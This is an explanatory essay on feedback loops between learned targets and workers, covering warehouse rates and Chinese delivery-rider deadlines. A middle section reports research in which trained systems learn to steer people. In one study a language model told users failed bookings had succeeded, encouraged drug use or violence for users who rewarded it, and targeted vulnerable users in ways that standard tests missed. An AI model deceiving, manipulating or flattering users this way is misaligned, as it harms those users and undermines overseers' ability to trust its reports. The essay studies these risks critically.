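If workers average 105 units an hour, the group needs $5/(20+5)$, or a fifth, of the workforce to work at 80 to bring the average down to 100.

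Over several rounds, though, the loop can amplify the group's effect. In the warehouse that settles at 120, suppose a fifth of the workers agree to stay at 100 whatever the target is. The average first falls to 116. That lowers the target, so the other workers ease off, which lowers the next target, and it eventually settles at 110.

The effect is larger in the runaway warehouse, where people work 5 units above any target until they reach their limit of 160. The group's output is the only part of the data that doesn't rise with the target.

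| Share of workers who stay at 100 | Where a target that would settle at 120 ends up | Where a runaway target ends up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 160 |
| 5% | about 116.5 | 157 |
| 10% | about 113.8 | 145 |
| 20% | 110 | 120 |

Workers who hold back together can therefore restore the brake that pooling removes, which one worker can't do alone. But they have to keep holding back while they miss the target. In the first warehouse, the group's members start 20 units below the target and are still 10 below when it settles. If the firm disciplines the slowest five percent, they will be the first it disciplines.

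### Whether the brake holds

People also need a reason to join. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, joining costs $c$, members gain $S(\alpha)$, and outsiders get a share $\gamma$ of that gain without doing anything. Joining pays when

$$S(\alpha) > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

If outsiders get half the gain, a group that is successful enough will attract more members. But a lower pooled target helps everyone equally, so outsiders get the full gain ($\gamma = 1$), and workers who consider only their own gains and losses never have a reason to join. They would need some other reason, such as loyalty to colleagues or pressure from them. The envelope-stuffing experiment suggests that such reasons can matter, since groups held back more when they had talked first.

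The firm can also leave the group's data out. If the warehouse discards the slowest fifth of its records, the target goes back to 120. A firm can more easily discard data without losing accuracy when workers have faked it. A false location may conflict with phone-mast data, but a rider who stops at every red light produces a slow time that is true. If the platform removes such times, its predictions will be too short for every careful rider. It might accept that if it values speed more than accuracy. A ratchet that ignores bad weeks has much the same effect.

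Researchers have since extended the theory. *Sync or Sink* (2025) derives bounds for groups that coordinate imperfectly, and *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) simulates two groups with different aims acting on the same model. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) covers several groups at once and tests its bounds on synthetic and US census data. A result in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) implies that larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

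*Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers firms that train with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. A firm might adopt it to protect people's privacy, but doing so could also make coordinated data less influential.

None of these is a trial on a working gig platform. The DoorDash simulation and the freelancers' résumés come closest, but neither involves a work target.

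Some evidence suggests that workers are getting better at organising. In *From Connective to Collective Action*, Wurm, Matthiesen and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 380,000 posts from ten years of an Uber drivers' forum and found that protests had become more collectively organised. *Gaming the Algorithm*, based on four months of fieldwork, argues that algorithmic control in China has given gig workers new tactics for strikes. Yolusever models log-offs and platform surveillance as an arms race that never settles.

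So far, there is stronger evidence that platforms close loopholes than that workers can lower a learned target. The arithmetic shows that a large enough group could lower it, provided its members keep their jobs and the firm doesn't discard their data.

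## When the system learns to steer people

The warehouse software described so far fits a prediction to the latest data without accounting for the fact that a higher target makes people speed up. Other software could predict what people would do under each possible target and choose the target with the best result. If that result builds up over weeks or months, changing people's behaviour can be a good way to improve it, whether or not anyone at the firm intended this.

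Software that steers people may keep raising the warehouse target past 120, the point where software that refits stops because its prediction is then correct.

### Following the slope through people's response

A learner that steers aims for the performatively optimal point, the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces. To find it, the learner must estimate the response map. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a method by Lin and Zrnic in which a firm deploys a range of models, records the data each one produces and fits a formula to the response. The firm then uses the formula to find the model with the lowest predicted loss.

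Suppose the warehouse tries targets of 100, 110 and 120 and records average outputs of 105, 112.5 and 120. A straight line through these points gives back the formula $30 + 0.75\theta$. Suppose also, as in an earlier example, that each extra unit on the target lowers the variance of output by 1, from 60 under the first target to 40 under the third. The expected squared error is then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = (30 + 0.75\theta - \theta)^2 + (160 - \theta).$$

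The first term is the squared gap between the target and average output, and the second is the variance. To reduce the total, the software can move $\theta$ in whichever direction the error falls. Writing $\mu$ for the average output $30 + 0.75\theta$, the slope of the error is

$$\mathrm{PR}'(\theta) = \underbrace{2(\theta-\mu)}_{\text{refitting}} + \underbrace{1.5(\mu-\theta) - 1}_{\text{steering}}.$$

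The refitting part is how the error would change if people went on working as they do now. Ordinary retraining uses only this part, so it stops at 120, where this part is zero. The steering part is how the error changes because people respond. At 120 it equals −1, so a slightly higher target would lower the error. Software that follows the whole slope keeps raising the target until it reaches 128, where the two parts are 4 and −4 and add up to zero.

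Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate learning from steering in a similar way. If $R(\phi,\theta)$ is the loss of model $\theta$ on the data that model $\phi$ produced, then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = R(\phi,\theta) + \big(R(\theta,\theta) - R(\phi,\theta)\big).$$

A target of 128 has an error of 104 on the data from a target of 120, compared with 40 for 120 itself. Refitting would therefore never produce 128. But once 128 is in force and people have adjusted, its error is 36. The bracket, which is the gain from steering, is 36 − 104 = −68.

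That gain comes from people becoming more alike, and losing people who are hard to predict has a similar effect. Suppose the variance around predicted output is 16 for each of 80 workers and 100 for each of another 20. The average squared error is 32.8, and it drops to 16 if the 20 leave. Software that scores itself on output rather than accuracy has an even more direct incentive to favour people who comply. Under the warehouse formula, a higher target always brings more output.

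The formula may also be wrong outside the range of targets the firm has tried. The straight line predicts an output of 126 under a target of 128, but if people give up on any target above 125, the real figure might be 100. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this misspecification error, and collecting more data at the same three targets wouldn't remove it. They describe a method by Xue and Sun that chooses the model with the best worst-case result across response maps close to the estimated one.

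A firm can test whether its targets are driving the pace of work by swapping them between comparable shifts, but this gives it the same data it would need to steer people. It could use the results to relax a target that pushes people too hard, or to find the one that gets the most work out of them.

### How much a firm can move people

A firm can steer only as far as people respond. Hardt and colleagues measure this with performative power, the largest average change in people's behaviour that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm:

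$$P = \max_{a}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\,\big|x_i(a) - x_i\big|.$$

Here $x_i$ is what person $i$ does now, $x_i(a)$ is what they would do if the firm took action $a$, and the bars stand for the distance between the two. The formula averages this distance over all $n$ people and takes the largest average that any action would produce. Suppose the warehouse target is 120 and the firm could choose anything from 100 to 130. A target of 100 would change output the most, from 120 to 105, so the firm's performative power is 15 units an hour.

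Hardt and colleagues prove that a model fitted to past data has a performative risk at most $4L_zP$ above the lowest possible, with $L_z$ as defined earlier. A firm with little power over people can therefore gain little by steering them.

A firm has less of this power when workers have other options. In the earlier promotion example, promotion was worth 10 and each point on the score took 2 units of effort, so the firm could get someone to raise their score by at most 5 points. If people can get something worth 6 elsewhere, promotion is worth only 4 more, and the limit falls to 2 points. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, the model has an equilibrium in which neither has any power. For workers who would lose their seniority or wait weeks for a new job, other firms are far from perfect substitutes.

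Personalised rules increase a firm's power to change behaviour. A single threshold of 60 affects only people who score from 55 up to 60, but with a separate threshold for each person, the firm could get everyone to gain 5 points. The same reasoning suggests that software that sets individual work targets can change a workforce's behaviour more than software that sets one target for everyone.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this kind of power on real search engines in *An engine not a camera*. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results and recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's first result down one place cut clicks on it by 42% on average. When the extension combined a lower position with adverts or shopping boxes, the drop was 66%, averaged over searches where such items normally appear. The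 effect of position seemed larger on Bing, but the estimate was less precise because participants used Bing less.

These figures give a lower bound on how far a search engine can redirect clicks. They don't show that Google's software had learned to use this power, or that anyone's preferences changed. Outsiders would find it harder to run a similar study of delivery work. They might change the deadline a rider sees, but the platform would still apply penalties based on its own deadline.

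### How a training method switched steering on

A system may be able to change people and be rewarded for doing so, yet never learn to do it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a system does learn to change people. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data caused by the system's own behaviour. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the system acts as though the incentive didn't exist.

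They built simple tests in which steering would be easy to spot. In one, an agent chooses in each round whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both that choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the agent to count only the current round, so it should defect. If it cooperated, it would be giving up reward now to improve its own future conditions, which is the unwanted behaviour in this test.

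With ordinary training, agents almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Many agents now cooperated, especially in large populations. An agent that had been cooperating scored 0 in the round that decided which agents to copy, while one that had been defecting scored −0.5. The selection step therefore favoured agents that had improved their own conditions, although the reward hadn't changed and no agent was planning ahead.

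A short horizon alone didn't guarantee the intended behaviour. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, even though they counted only the current round and there was no population to select from. An agent usually repeats its last choice, so it had mostly seen cooperation follow cooperation and defection follow defection, which made cooperation look better than it was.

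They also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed readers' interests and their loyalty to the service. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy sooner and made readers' interests change faster and further. It increased these shifts only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker recommenders couldn't exploit the incentive. Because the researchers built the shifts into the simulation, their results show that a training method can amplify them but not how large they would be among real readers.

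Managers could produce the same kind of selection without meaning to. Suppose a firm runs a different version of its target-setting software in each of twenty warehouses, and every quarter replaces the four least accurate versions with copies of the four most accurate. Each version only refits to its latest data. But if a version's targets happen to make workers more uniform, or drive out those who are hard to predict, it will score well on accuracy and the firm will copy it to other warehouses.

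### When people's standards change

Steering can also affect how people judge the system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function, the standard by which they rate the system's actions, can change because of those actions.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them. His first exposure counts as −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them and plans at least three steps ahead, it gets the highest total by converting him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple case where a person's standards can change once and never change back. If the best long-run average rating after the change is higher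 than any available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

Something similar could happen with a scheduling app that learns from workers' weekly ratings. Workers might rate a hard pace badly at first, then get used to it and rate it as normal. The later ratings would count in favour of raising the pace, although the workers might have refused it if asked at the start.

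Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that a language model could learn to exploit the people who rate it. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model, on approval and disapproval from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because admitting an error brought bad ratings. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users would reward it for agreeing.

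In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users would reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise them from details of their background and gave acceptable advice to nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the change. Averages could hide a similar pattern in a workforce if software that sets individual targets pushed hardest on the few people least likely to resist.

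Adding safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, although the model did better on safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the first model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead. No real users took part, and training covered conversations of only one or two steps because longer ones made it unstable.

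### What later studies found

More recent work includes systems that companies use. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender that learns directly from what its users do. In live tests, this method raised watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for training on a separate model of what users like. The report argues that real feedback reflects people's preferences and is harder to exploit than a model of them. But watch time could have risen because the recommendations improved or because people's habits changed, and this comparison can't distinguish the two.

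*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that models of user approval were unsuitable as a direct training reward for a chatbot in commercial use. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and often skipped it after a useful clarifying question. A system that learned from these signals would therefore favour flattery and long answers. The developers used the signals only as an extra score when ranking possible answers for training.

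*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training a model on people's preferences increases its tendency to agree with them too readily when flattering answers are over-represented among the original model's highest-reward answers. Training then makes those answers more common, even if nobody set out to reward flattery.

Developers can also train a system against an estimated response map instead of real people. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) builds a model of how users react and trains a recommender to get the most engagement from it. The recommender did better than the alternatives in the simulation. The study attributes 48% of the simulator's errors to choices that were inherently random or depended on information it lacked, and describes the simulator as a useful stand-in for human behaviour but not a reliable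 guide to it.

These studies show that developers optimise deployed systems for user reactions and that rewarding those reactions can favour flattery. They don't measure whether a deployed system has made people easier to predict or satisfy.

### Proposed remedies and their costs

A system that counts only immediate reward has no incentive to change people in order to earn more reward later. The main objection to such short horizons is that some harmful influence raises reward immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts a click now but erodes users' trust in the service afterwards, so a longer horizon would discourage it. Similarly, software that counts only today's output is not penalised for setting a pace that injures people six months later. A longer horizon might capture the lost output, but not if the firm quickly replaces anyone who gets hurt.

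Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none of them stayed to benefit from the changes it had made. This "context swapping" brought unwanted cooperation close to its ordinary level in most of the simple tests, but it didn't work in the news simulation. A firm could similarly rotate versions of its software between warehouses. But if every version changes people in the same direction, each one gets workers whom the others have already changed.

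*MONA* (2025) keeps the short horizon but adds an overseer's estimate of how much each action will help in future. The system can then take steps that help later, provided the overseer can see their value, but it has no incentive to pursue a long plan that the overseer doesn't understand. It might still exploit the overseer's judgement in a single step, which the paper describes as easier to deal with. In a warehouse, much would depend on the overseer, because a manager who wanted more output might approve every small increase in the target.

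Another approach leaves certain kinds of gain out of the score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses a diagram of causes and effects to decide which of an action's consequences should count. Suppose a new work plan raises output by 8 units an hour, 5 from shorter walks and 3 from people hurrying. A path-specific score would credit the plan with only 5. But the firm would have to know how much of the gain came from hurrying, which ordinary output records don't show. Ignoring that gain also doesn't protect anyone from having to hurry, because the software would still choose the plan with the shortest walks even if it were the most exhausting.

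Carroll and colleagues consider related objectives based on how people would have developed without the system. One rates each action by the standards people would have held then, but it can still reward influencing people and doesn't reward helping them improve their standards. Another forbids the system from changing how people's standards develop. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy this allows is doing nothing.

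They also propose allowing influence only when the person would prefer the result to inaction under every standard they might come to hold. This would permit help that everyone welcomes, but strong opposition under just one standard is enough to block an action. All eight objectives they compare either risk unwanted influence or can be too cautious to be useful.

Preventing all influence would be a mistake in any case. Krueger and colleagues point out that a collision alarm is supposed to change how people drive. A system that steered warehouse workers towards safer lifting would also change their behaviour for a good reason.

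### Whether work software steers in this way

None of these studies examined software that manages work, so they provide no evidence that any such system in use has learned to steer people. Refitting or a manager's decision alone could explain the rising targets in the accounts of Meituan, Ele.me and Amazon. Stephens's testimony mentions targets based on recent rates, but it doesn't mention software that compared the long-term effects of different targets.

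A target that rises through refitting could look the same to an outsider as one that rises because the software is steering people. Internal records could show the difference. An inspector would need to know whether the software's score includes output from later weeks, and whether engineers compare versions of the software by how people behave under them.

A firm could steer its workers without advanced AI. Hardt and colleagues count A/B testing, in which a firm tries different versions of something on randomly chosen people, as one way to optimise for people's responses. An analyst does this by giving three groups of riders different deadlines and keeping the deadline that produces the most deliveries.

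## Delivery deadlines, tracking and traffic violations

Food delivery in China is the best-known real case of a deadline that tightens as people meet it. Between 2016 and 2019, riders for Meituan and Ele.me got less and less time for each order, and many broke traffic laws to keep up. It is less clear whether the deadlines got shorter because software had learned from those riders or because managers wanted faster deliveries.

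### How the platforms work out a delivery time

A rider's phone logs the rider's position and when they accept and finish each order. *A Survey on Service Route and Time Prediction in Instant Delivery* (2023) describes these logs as the foundation for models that predict routes and arrival times. Ele.me has used a neural network to predict the total time from order to delivery, according to *STTM* (2024). Meituan trained a newer route model on 10 million routes that couriers had ridden, and *MRGRP* (2025) reports that the model's routes cut the average error in arrival times by 14.61%.

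A model trained to predict delivery times from past trips scores well by matching what riders do, whether or not it is legal. If most riders go the wrong way down a one-way street to reach a hospital, a prediction based on the legal detour will be too long. Training will shorten that prediction unless engineers remove the illegal trips from the data.

The platform then has to turn predictions into deadlines. According to a summary of an engineering post by Meituan, the company's model treats lateness as worse than earliness. Each minute of error costs 1.2 on one side of the target and 1.8 on the other. If the higher cost applies when food arrives after the predicted time $\theta$, the loss for a delivery that takes $y$ minutes is

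$$\ell(y;\theta)=\begin{cases}1.8\,(y-\theta) & \text{if } y>\theta,\\ 1.2\,(\theta-y) & \text{if } y\le\theta.\end{cases}$$

Adding a minute to the prediction lowers the penalty by 1.8 for every late delivery and raises it by 1.2 for every early one. The two effects cancel out when 40% of deliveries are late, so the best prediction is the time that 60% of deliveries meet. Amazon's pre-pandemic warehouse target worked in much the same way: it was the rate that 75% of employees already reached. Meituan then adds minutes to the prediction based on the distance, the price of the order and how uncertain the prediction is.

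In September 2021 Meituan said it calculated four delivery times for each order and gave the rider the longest, according to Caixin Global's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021). One came from a machine-learning model. The other three, which Meituan called "protection times", reflected conditions in the city, the usual length of each step in a delivery, and the distance.

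Suppose the model gives 34 minutes and the protection times are 36, 35 and 38. The rider gets 38, the longest of the four, even if faster riding brings the model's estimate down to 30. But the protection times could fall too, depending on how Meituan calculates them. Faster riding could shorten the usual time for each step, and even a time per kilometre will fall if engineers keep recalculating it from recent trips. Meituan's account dates from 2021, so we can't learn from it how the company set deadlines in the years when they were getting shorter.

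### What a late delivery cost

Meituan and Ele.me relied on two kinds of riders. Full-time riders belonged to a local station, worked shifts and took the orders the system gave them. Gig riders signed up through the app and could choose their orders. Both lost money when they were late, as the *Renwu* investigation translated by Chuang describes.

A gig rider who was even a minute late lost half the delivery fee. Zheng and Wu (2022), in *Producing speed on demand*, heard much the same in Beijing in July 2018, when they interviewed 27 riders and three station managers from one of China's largest platforms. Riders said they could also lose the right to choose convenient orders if their punctuality record was poor. The app shut them out for a day after too many late deliveries.

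Full-time riders faced smaller deductions but more pressure from management. One rider in Hunan lost one mao (a tenth of a yuan) per order when their on-time rate fell below 98%, and two when it fell below 97%. If more than about 3% of orders were late, the station could lose part of its income. The platforms also ranked their stations each year, and the bottom tenth in every region risked elimination. Because this threshold was relative, station managers had to keep up with neighbouring stations whatever the deadline was.

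A single late order could cost a rider a whole bonus. In one city, gig riders earned an extra 140 yuan if they delivered 140 orders in a week with 97% on time. A rider with 140 orders could deliver four late and still get the bonus, but a fifth late order lost all of it, as much as the rider would earn from more than twenty deliveries at 6.5 yuan each.

Riders had little control over much of their delivery time. One rider described waiting 40 minutes for a restaurant to make soup. Another was late with six orders because he couldn't get into a crowded hospital lift.

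Suppose a rider has 38 minutes for an order that has to travel 3 km. Getting to the restaurant takes 8 minutes, waiting for the food takes 12, and the lift at the other end takes 6. The rider has 12 minutes left for the 3 km, so they have to average 15 km/h. If the kitchen takes 6 minutes longer, they have to average 30 km/h.

Since April 2019, Chinese standards have limited electric scooters to 25 km/h. *Renwu* spoke to more than 30 riders, and none had a scooter that complied. Their scooters could typically reach about 40 km/h. *Labor-right Protecting Dispatch of Meal Delivery Platforms* (2021) attributes some of riders' speeding to waits at restaurants and proposes a way of assigning orders that keeps these waits short.

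### From 60 minutes to 38

A man who managed a Meituan station for three years, identified by the pseudonym Jin Zhuangzhuang, told *Renwu* that the longest time allowed for a 3 km delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018.

Riders described similar cuts elsewhere. In October 2019, an Ele.me rider in Beijing was given 30 minutes for a 2 km delivery. His shortest limit for that distance had previously been 32 minutes. Around the same time, a Meituan rider in Chongqing noticed that the time limit for orders over similar distances had fallen from 50 minutes to 35. His roommate now had at most 30 minutes for anything within 3 km. These figures are the riders' recollections, but *Renwu* also cites data showing that the industry's average delivery time fell by 10 minutes between 2016 and 2019.

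The feedback loop in Jin's figures appears to be settling, since the delivery time limit fell by 15 minutes and then by 7. Hardt's method, which divides each change by the previous one, gives a feedback strength of about 0.47. At that strength, the limit would level off at about 32 minutes, close to the 30 minutes in Chongqing.

But this proves very little, because any two shrinking cuts would give a ratio below 1, and other causes could have produced both. Jin was also describing the longest time allowed, not a typical prediction, and limits of 60 and 45 minutes look like numbers somebody chose. He also recalled the platform's "speed up" notices, which suggest a decision by managers.

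### The "inverse algorithm"

Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has been in contact with nearly a hundred riders. She told *Renwu* that their rule-breaking was a kind of "inverse algorithm". She seems to mean that the software sets a time and riders work backwards to find a way of riding that meets it. She thought the most important cause of the growing number of accidents was that delivery times kept getting shorter.

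A rider on the edge of Shanghai said he rode against traffic on almost every order and saved about five minutes each time. Another estimated that obeying every traffic law would halve the number of orders he could deliver. Zhu Dahe, the Ele.me rider in Beijing, obeyed the law at first. He lost pay every day for lateness and thought he was bad at the job. Later he learned the roads, started riding against traffic and was rarely late.

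Such shortcuts could shorten a learned deadline, but the effect depends on how many riders take them. Suppose ten riders cover the same route, which takes 30 minutes legally and 25 against the traffic. Under Meituan's loss, as interpreted above, the best prediction is still 30 minutes if five of them break the law. If seven do, it drops to 25, and the three who obey the law are five minutes late. A prediction based on the average would fall by half a minute for each rider who took the shortcut.

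A system can also set deadlines that assume illegal riding without having learned this from riders' behaviour. A video blogger who worked briefly for Meituan found that the app gave her walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic. It calculated her delivery time from the shortest route, even when most of that route went the wrong way. Another rider complained that the system had used a straight-line distance of 5 km for a trip that was 7 km by road. At 15 km/h, the extra 2 km takes eight minutes. Deadlines like these would be too short on the first day, before any rider had sped up. Correcting the map would fix them, but retraining on the times of riders who had followed the bad directions might reinforce the error.

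### What the police figures can show

Chinese police counts confirm that many riders were getting hurt. But they are much weaker evidence that shorter deadlines were the cause.

| Shanghai, parcel and food couriers together | Crashes | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2017 | 117 | 9 | 134 |
| First half of 2019 | 325 | 5 | 324 |

The 2017 figures come from Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) and the 2019 figures from Caixin, which adds that Ele.me and Meituan riders each accounted for about a third of the 2019 crashes. At the 2019 rate, a full year would have brought 650 crashes, more than five times as many as in 2017. Deaths would have risen from 9 to 10. If riding had become five times as dangerous, deaths should have risen much more. Police may have started recording more minor crashes, or minor crashes may have become more common while serious ones did not.

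The counts also have to be divided by the number of orders to measure the risk per order. Meituan alone delivered 2.5 billion orders in the third quarter of 2019, after years of fast growth. If orders triple while crashes double, the risk per order falls by a third, even though there are more crashes.

Counts of traffic violations also depend on enforcement. Guangzhou's police reported 2,000 violations by delivery riders in September 2018, half of them by Meituan riders. But Meituan had 64.6% of the national market by the first half of 2019, so that share doesn't show that its riders broke the rules more often than others. In Shanghai's Pudong district, where police required riders to wear numbered vests, *Renwu*'s reporters saw more than 70% of riders wearing them at busier times for police and far fewer after dark.

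Other road users also run red lights. *Analysis of Traffic Crashes Caused by Motorcyclists Running Red Lights* cites a study in the Chinese city of Changsha that found rates of 18.64% among motorcyclists, 18.74% among cyclists and 18.54% among pedestrians, but 0.14% among motorists. A delivery rider who runs a red light may therefore not be doing so because of a deadline. To isolate the effect of deadlines, a study would have to compare delivery riders with other people on similar vehicles, or the same riders under longer and shorter time limits.

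### What surveys of riders add

*Reducing traffic violations in the online food delivery industry* reports a survey in Xi'an, where 70.44% of deliveries covered 2 to 4 km and the most common workload was 30 to 40 orders a day. Platforms and restaurants usually allowed 30 to 40 minutes per order, but riders generally had only 20 to 30 minutes, or even less, after collecting the food. Most orders came at lunch and dinner, so riders had to fit much of the day's work into a few hours.

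*A decision tree model for traffic accident prediction among food delivery riders* found that 45.1% of the riders it studied in Thailand had been in a traffic accident, and it cites studies with figures of 38% in Italy and 54% in Vietnam. These percentages can't be compared directly if riders had been in the job for different lengths of time or if the studies counted different kinds of accident. The Thai model identified job stress, fatigue, sleep, riding in the rain and modified motorcycles as key risk factors. Deadlines could contribute to several of these, but so could long hours and low pay.

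*Delivery workers' subordinate work in delivery platform companies and street accidents* links running red lights to pressure from delivery platforms, yet 88% of the workers in the study wore helmets. Holmström and Milgrom's model of speed and care would predict that riders give up precautions that take time, such as stopping at lights, and keep those that take almost none, such as wearing a helmet. The helmet figure is only suggestive evidence of time pressure rather than general carelessness, since riders may also wear helmets because the police or their platforms check.

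These surveys make it likely that time pressure contributes to dangerous riding, but they don't measure how large the effect of a deadline is, such as how many more crashes happen when it is shortened by five minutes. Pay per delivery also creates time pressure, even when no deadline is close, because riders don't earn while they wait at red lights.

### Did the software learn from speeding?

In Caixin's account, faster riding led to shorter deadlines. Several parts of this are well supported. Platforms trained models on riders' recorded times, and riders broke traffic laws to save time. At Meituan, a trained model produced at least one of the estimates used to set the deadline. But the published evidence doesn't show that faster recorded times caused the deadline cuts from 2016 to 2019.

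Orders may also have become denser. If many people near a rider are ordering, the rider can start 1 km from the restaurant instead of 2 km, which saves four minutes at 15 km/h without speeding. Caixin reported that Meituan attributed its 2019 profits partly to "higher order density". Meituan's cost per order fell by 0.12 yuan in a year. But density doesn't always speed up an individual order, because it also lets the platform give one rider more orders at once. The system usually assigned three to five together.

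Competition gave the platforms a reason to shorten delivery times even if no rider had sped up. In November 2016, Meituan's founder was already advertising deliveries within 28 minutes. In busy areas, restaurants could often choose between two stations of the same platform, and they preferred the one whose riders arrived sooner. Customers also came to expect faster deliveries. One man in Shanghai used to watch a 45-minute television episode while he waited. After he got used to deliveries in 26 minutes, he phoned five times when a rider once took more than 30. This is also a feedback loop, but it works through customers' patience and doesn't require machine learning.

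The platforms also showed customers an earlier delivery time than the rider's deadline. One Meituan rider discovered this when a customer complained that an order was late while the rider still had ten minutes to deliver it. A bad review could cost a full-time rider money, so the customer's time acted as a second, tighter deadline, which would have remained even if the official one were extended.

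Station managers could also override the software. At Jin's station, the system stopped giving riders new orders once they had 12, but he could assign more by hand, up to 26. An Ele.me supervisor told *Renwu* that such intervention was meant to push riders to the limits of their speed, not to help them.

Zheng and Wu's interviews support this wider view. Zheng and Wu argue that riders, restaurants, customers and the platform together produce delivery speed. Experienced riders often ignored the route on the screen and planned their own, sometimes with ten or twelve orders to deliver. They also avoided orders to tall buildings and gated estates, knowing that a newcomer would eventually take them.

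This sorting would distort the records that a model learns from. Veterans would look faster than newcomers partly because they had easier orders. A model that attributed the difference to the riders would predict too short a time whenever a veteran had to deliver to a tower block. Zheng and Wu didn't track deadlines over time, so their interviews can't show which cause shortened the deadlines.

A local police crackdown could provide a better test. If it slowed riders in one district, a learned deadline there should get longer once the slower times entered the data, while deadlines elsewhere stayed the same. A deadline set by managers would probably not change until somebody decided to change it. The platforms have the records to make this comparison.

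On present evidence, it is plausible that Meituan's software set deadlines using delivery times that earlier deadlines had produced, and the company had the components for such a feedback loop. But managers' decisions, made under competitive pressure, are a simpler explanation for the deadlines of 60, 45 and 38 minutes.

### What the companies changed

Both companies responded within about a day of *Renwu*'s article in September 2020. Meituan promised riders an eight-minute buffer, and Ele.me added a button that let customers grant five or ten extra minutes. Ele.me also said it would stop penalising late riders who had good records, according to Sixth Tone's *After Viral Exposé, China's Takeout Platforms Vow to 'Do Better'*. Many critics objected that the button shifted responsibility for reform from the platform to its users, according to Carnegie Endowment (2022).

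If a platform learns deadlines from past delivery times, adding a buffer could lengthen the deadlines by more than the buffer itself. Suppose the average delivery time is 15 minutes plus half the deadline, and the platform uses the last average as the next deadline. The deadline settles at 30 minutes. If the platform then adds 8 minutes to every prediction, the first new deadline is 38 minutes. Riders slow down, their average rises to 34, and the next deadline is 42. The deadline eventually settles at 46 minutes, 16 more than before the buffer.

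However, riders might use the extra minutes to take more orders instead of slowing down, as one commenter quoted by Sixth Tone predicted. That seems likely for people who are paid per delivery. Each order would then take longer to arrive, and the deadline could still lengthen, but the riding would be no safer.

The 2021 changes followed new government guidelines on riders' working conditions. Meituan explained its four estimates and said it was working on adding extra time for bad weather, holiday surges and slow restaurants, and on showing customers a range of arrival times instead of an exact minute. Riders interviewed by Seow and Zhang (2021) were sceptical. One said that riders took the blame for delays and that the system made it hard to reject orders from slow restaurants.

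In 2025 the platforms began to replace fines for lateness with points. *Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers* (Li, 2025) describes a scheme at Ele.me, by then renamed Taobao Instant Commerce, in which riders gain points for punctual deliveries and lose them for late ones. The scheme covered dozens of cities by December. Meituan was testing a similar policy in more than 70 cities, and JD.com, a newer rival, was testing one in 25.

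Deducting points probably softens the penalty, since riders no longer lose half the fee for one late order. But if a higher score brings higher earnings, lateness still costs them money, though later and less visibly. The effect on how they ride would depend on how much income they lose with each point, and on whether they know this.

Li reports that traffic violations and accidents among riders fell after Taobao Instant Commerce introduced its new algorithm, but gives no figures. Even with figures, it would be hard to credit the fall to the points, because the company had also changed its routes. A Shanghai rider told Li that he no longer got directions to ride against the traffic. Smart helmets also let riders accept orders without touching their phones, and the software allowed for traffic jams and slow kitchens.

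On 31 July 2026, Meituan and Taobao Flash (formerly Ele.me) began pausing riders' delivery countdowns at red lights in Suzhou. Pilots in parts of Beijing, Wuxi and Qingdao followed in August, according to Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026). When a rider stops, Meituan's app shows a countdown to the green light and adds the waiting time to the deadline. Meituan was considering expanding to more than 20 other cities and expected to cover over a million riders by the end of the year.

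Before this, Meituan had estimated red-light time from past data and predictions, so riders who ran red lights could have shortened the deadlines. Suppose a route has six lights with an average wait of 30 seconds, or three minutes in all. If riders run half of them, they wait only a minute and a half. A model trained on that behaviour would allow only that much time, and anyone who stopped at every light would fall a minute and a half behind. Under the new system, Meituan combines light timings from traffic authorities with the rider's position and route. A rider who waits three minutes gets three extra minutes, even if other riders run the lights.

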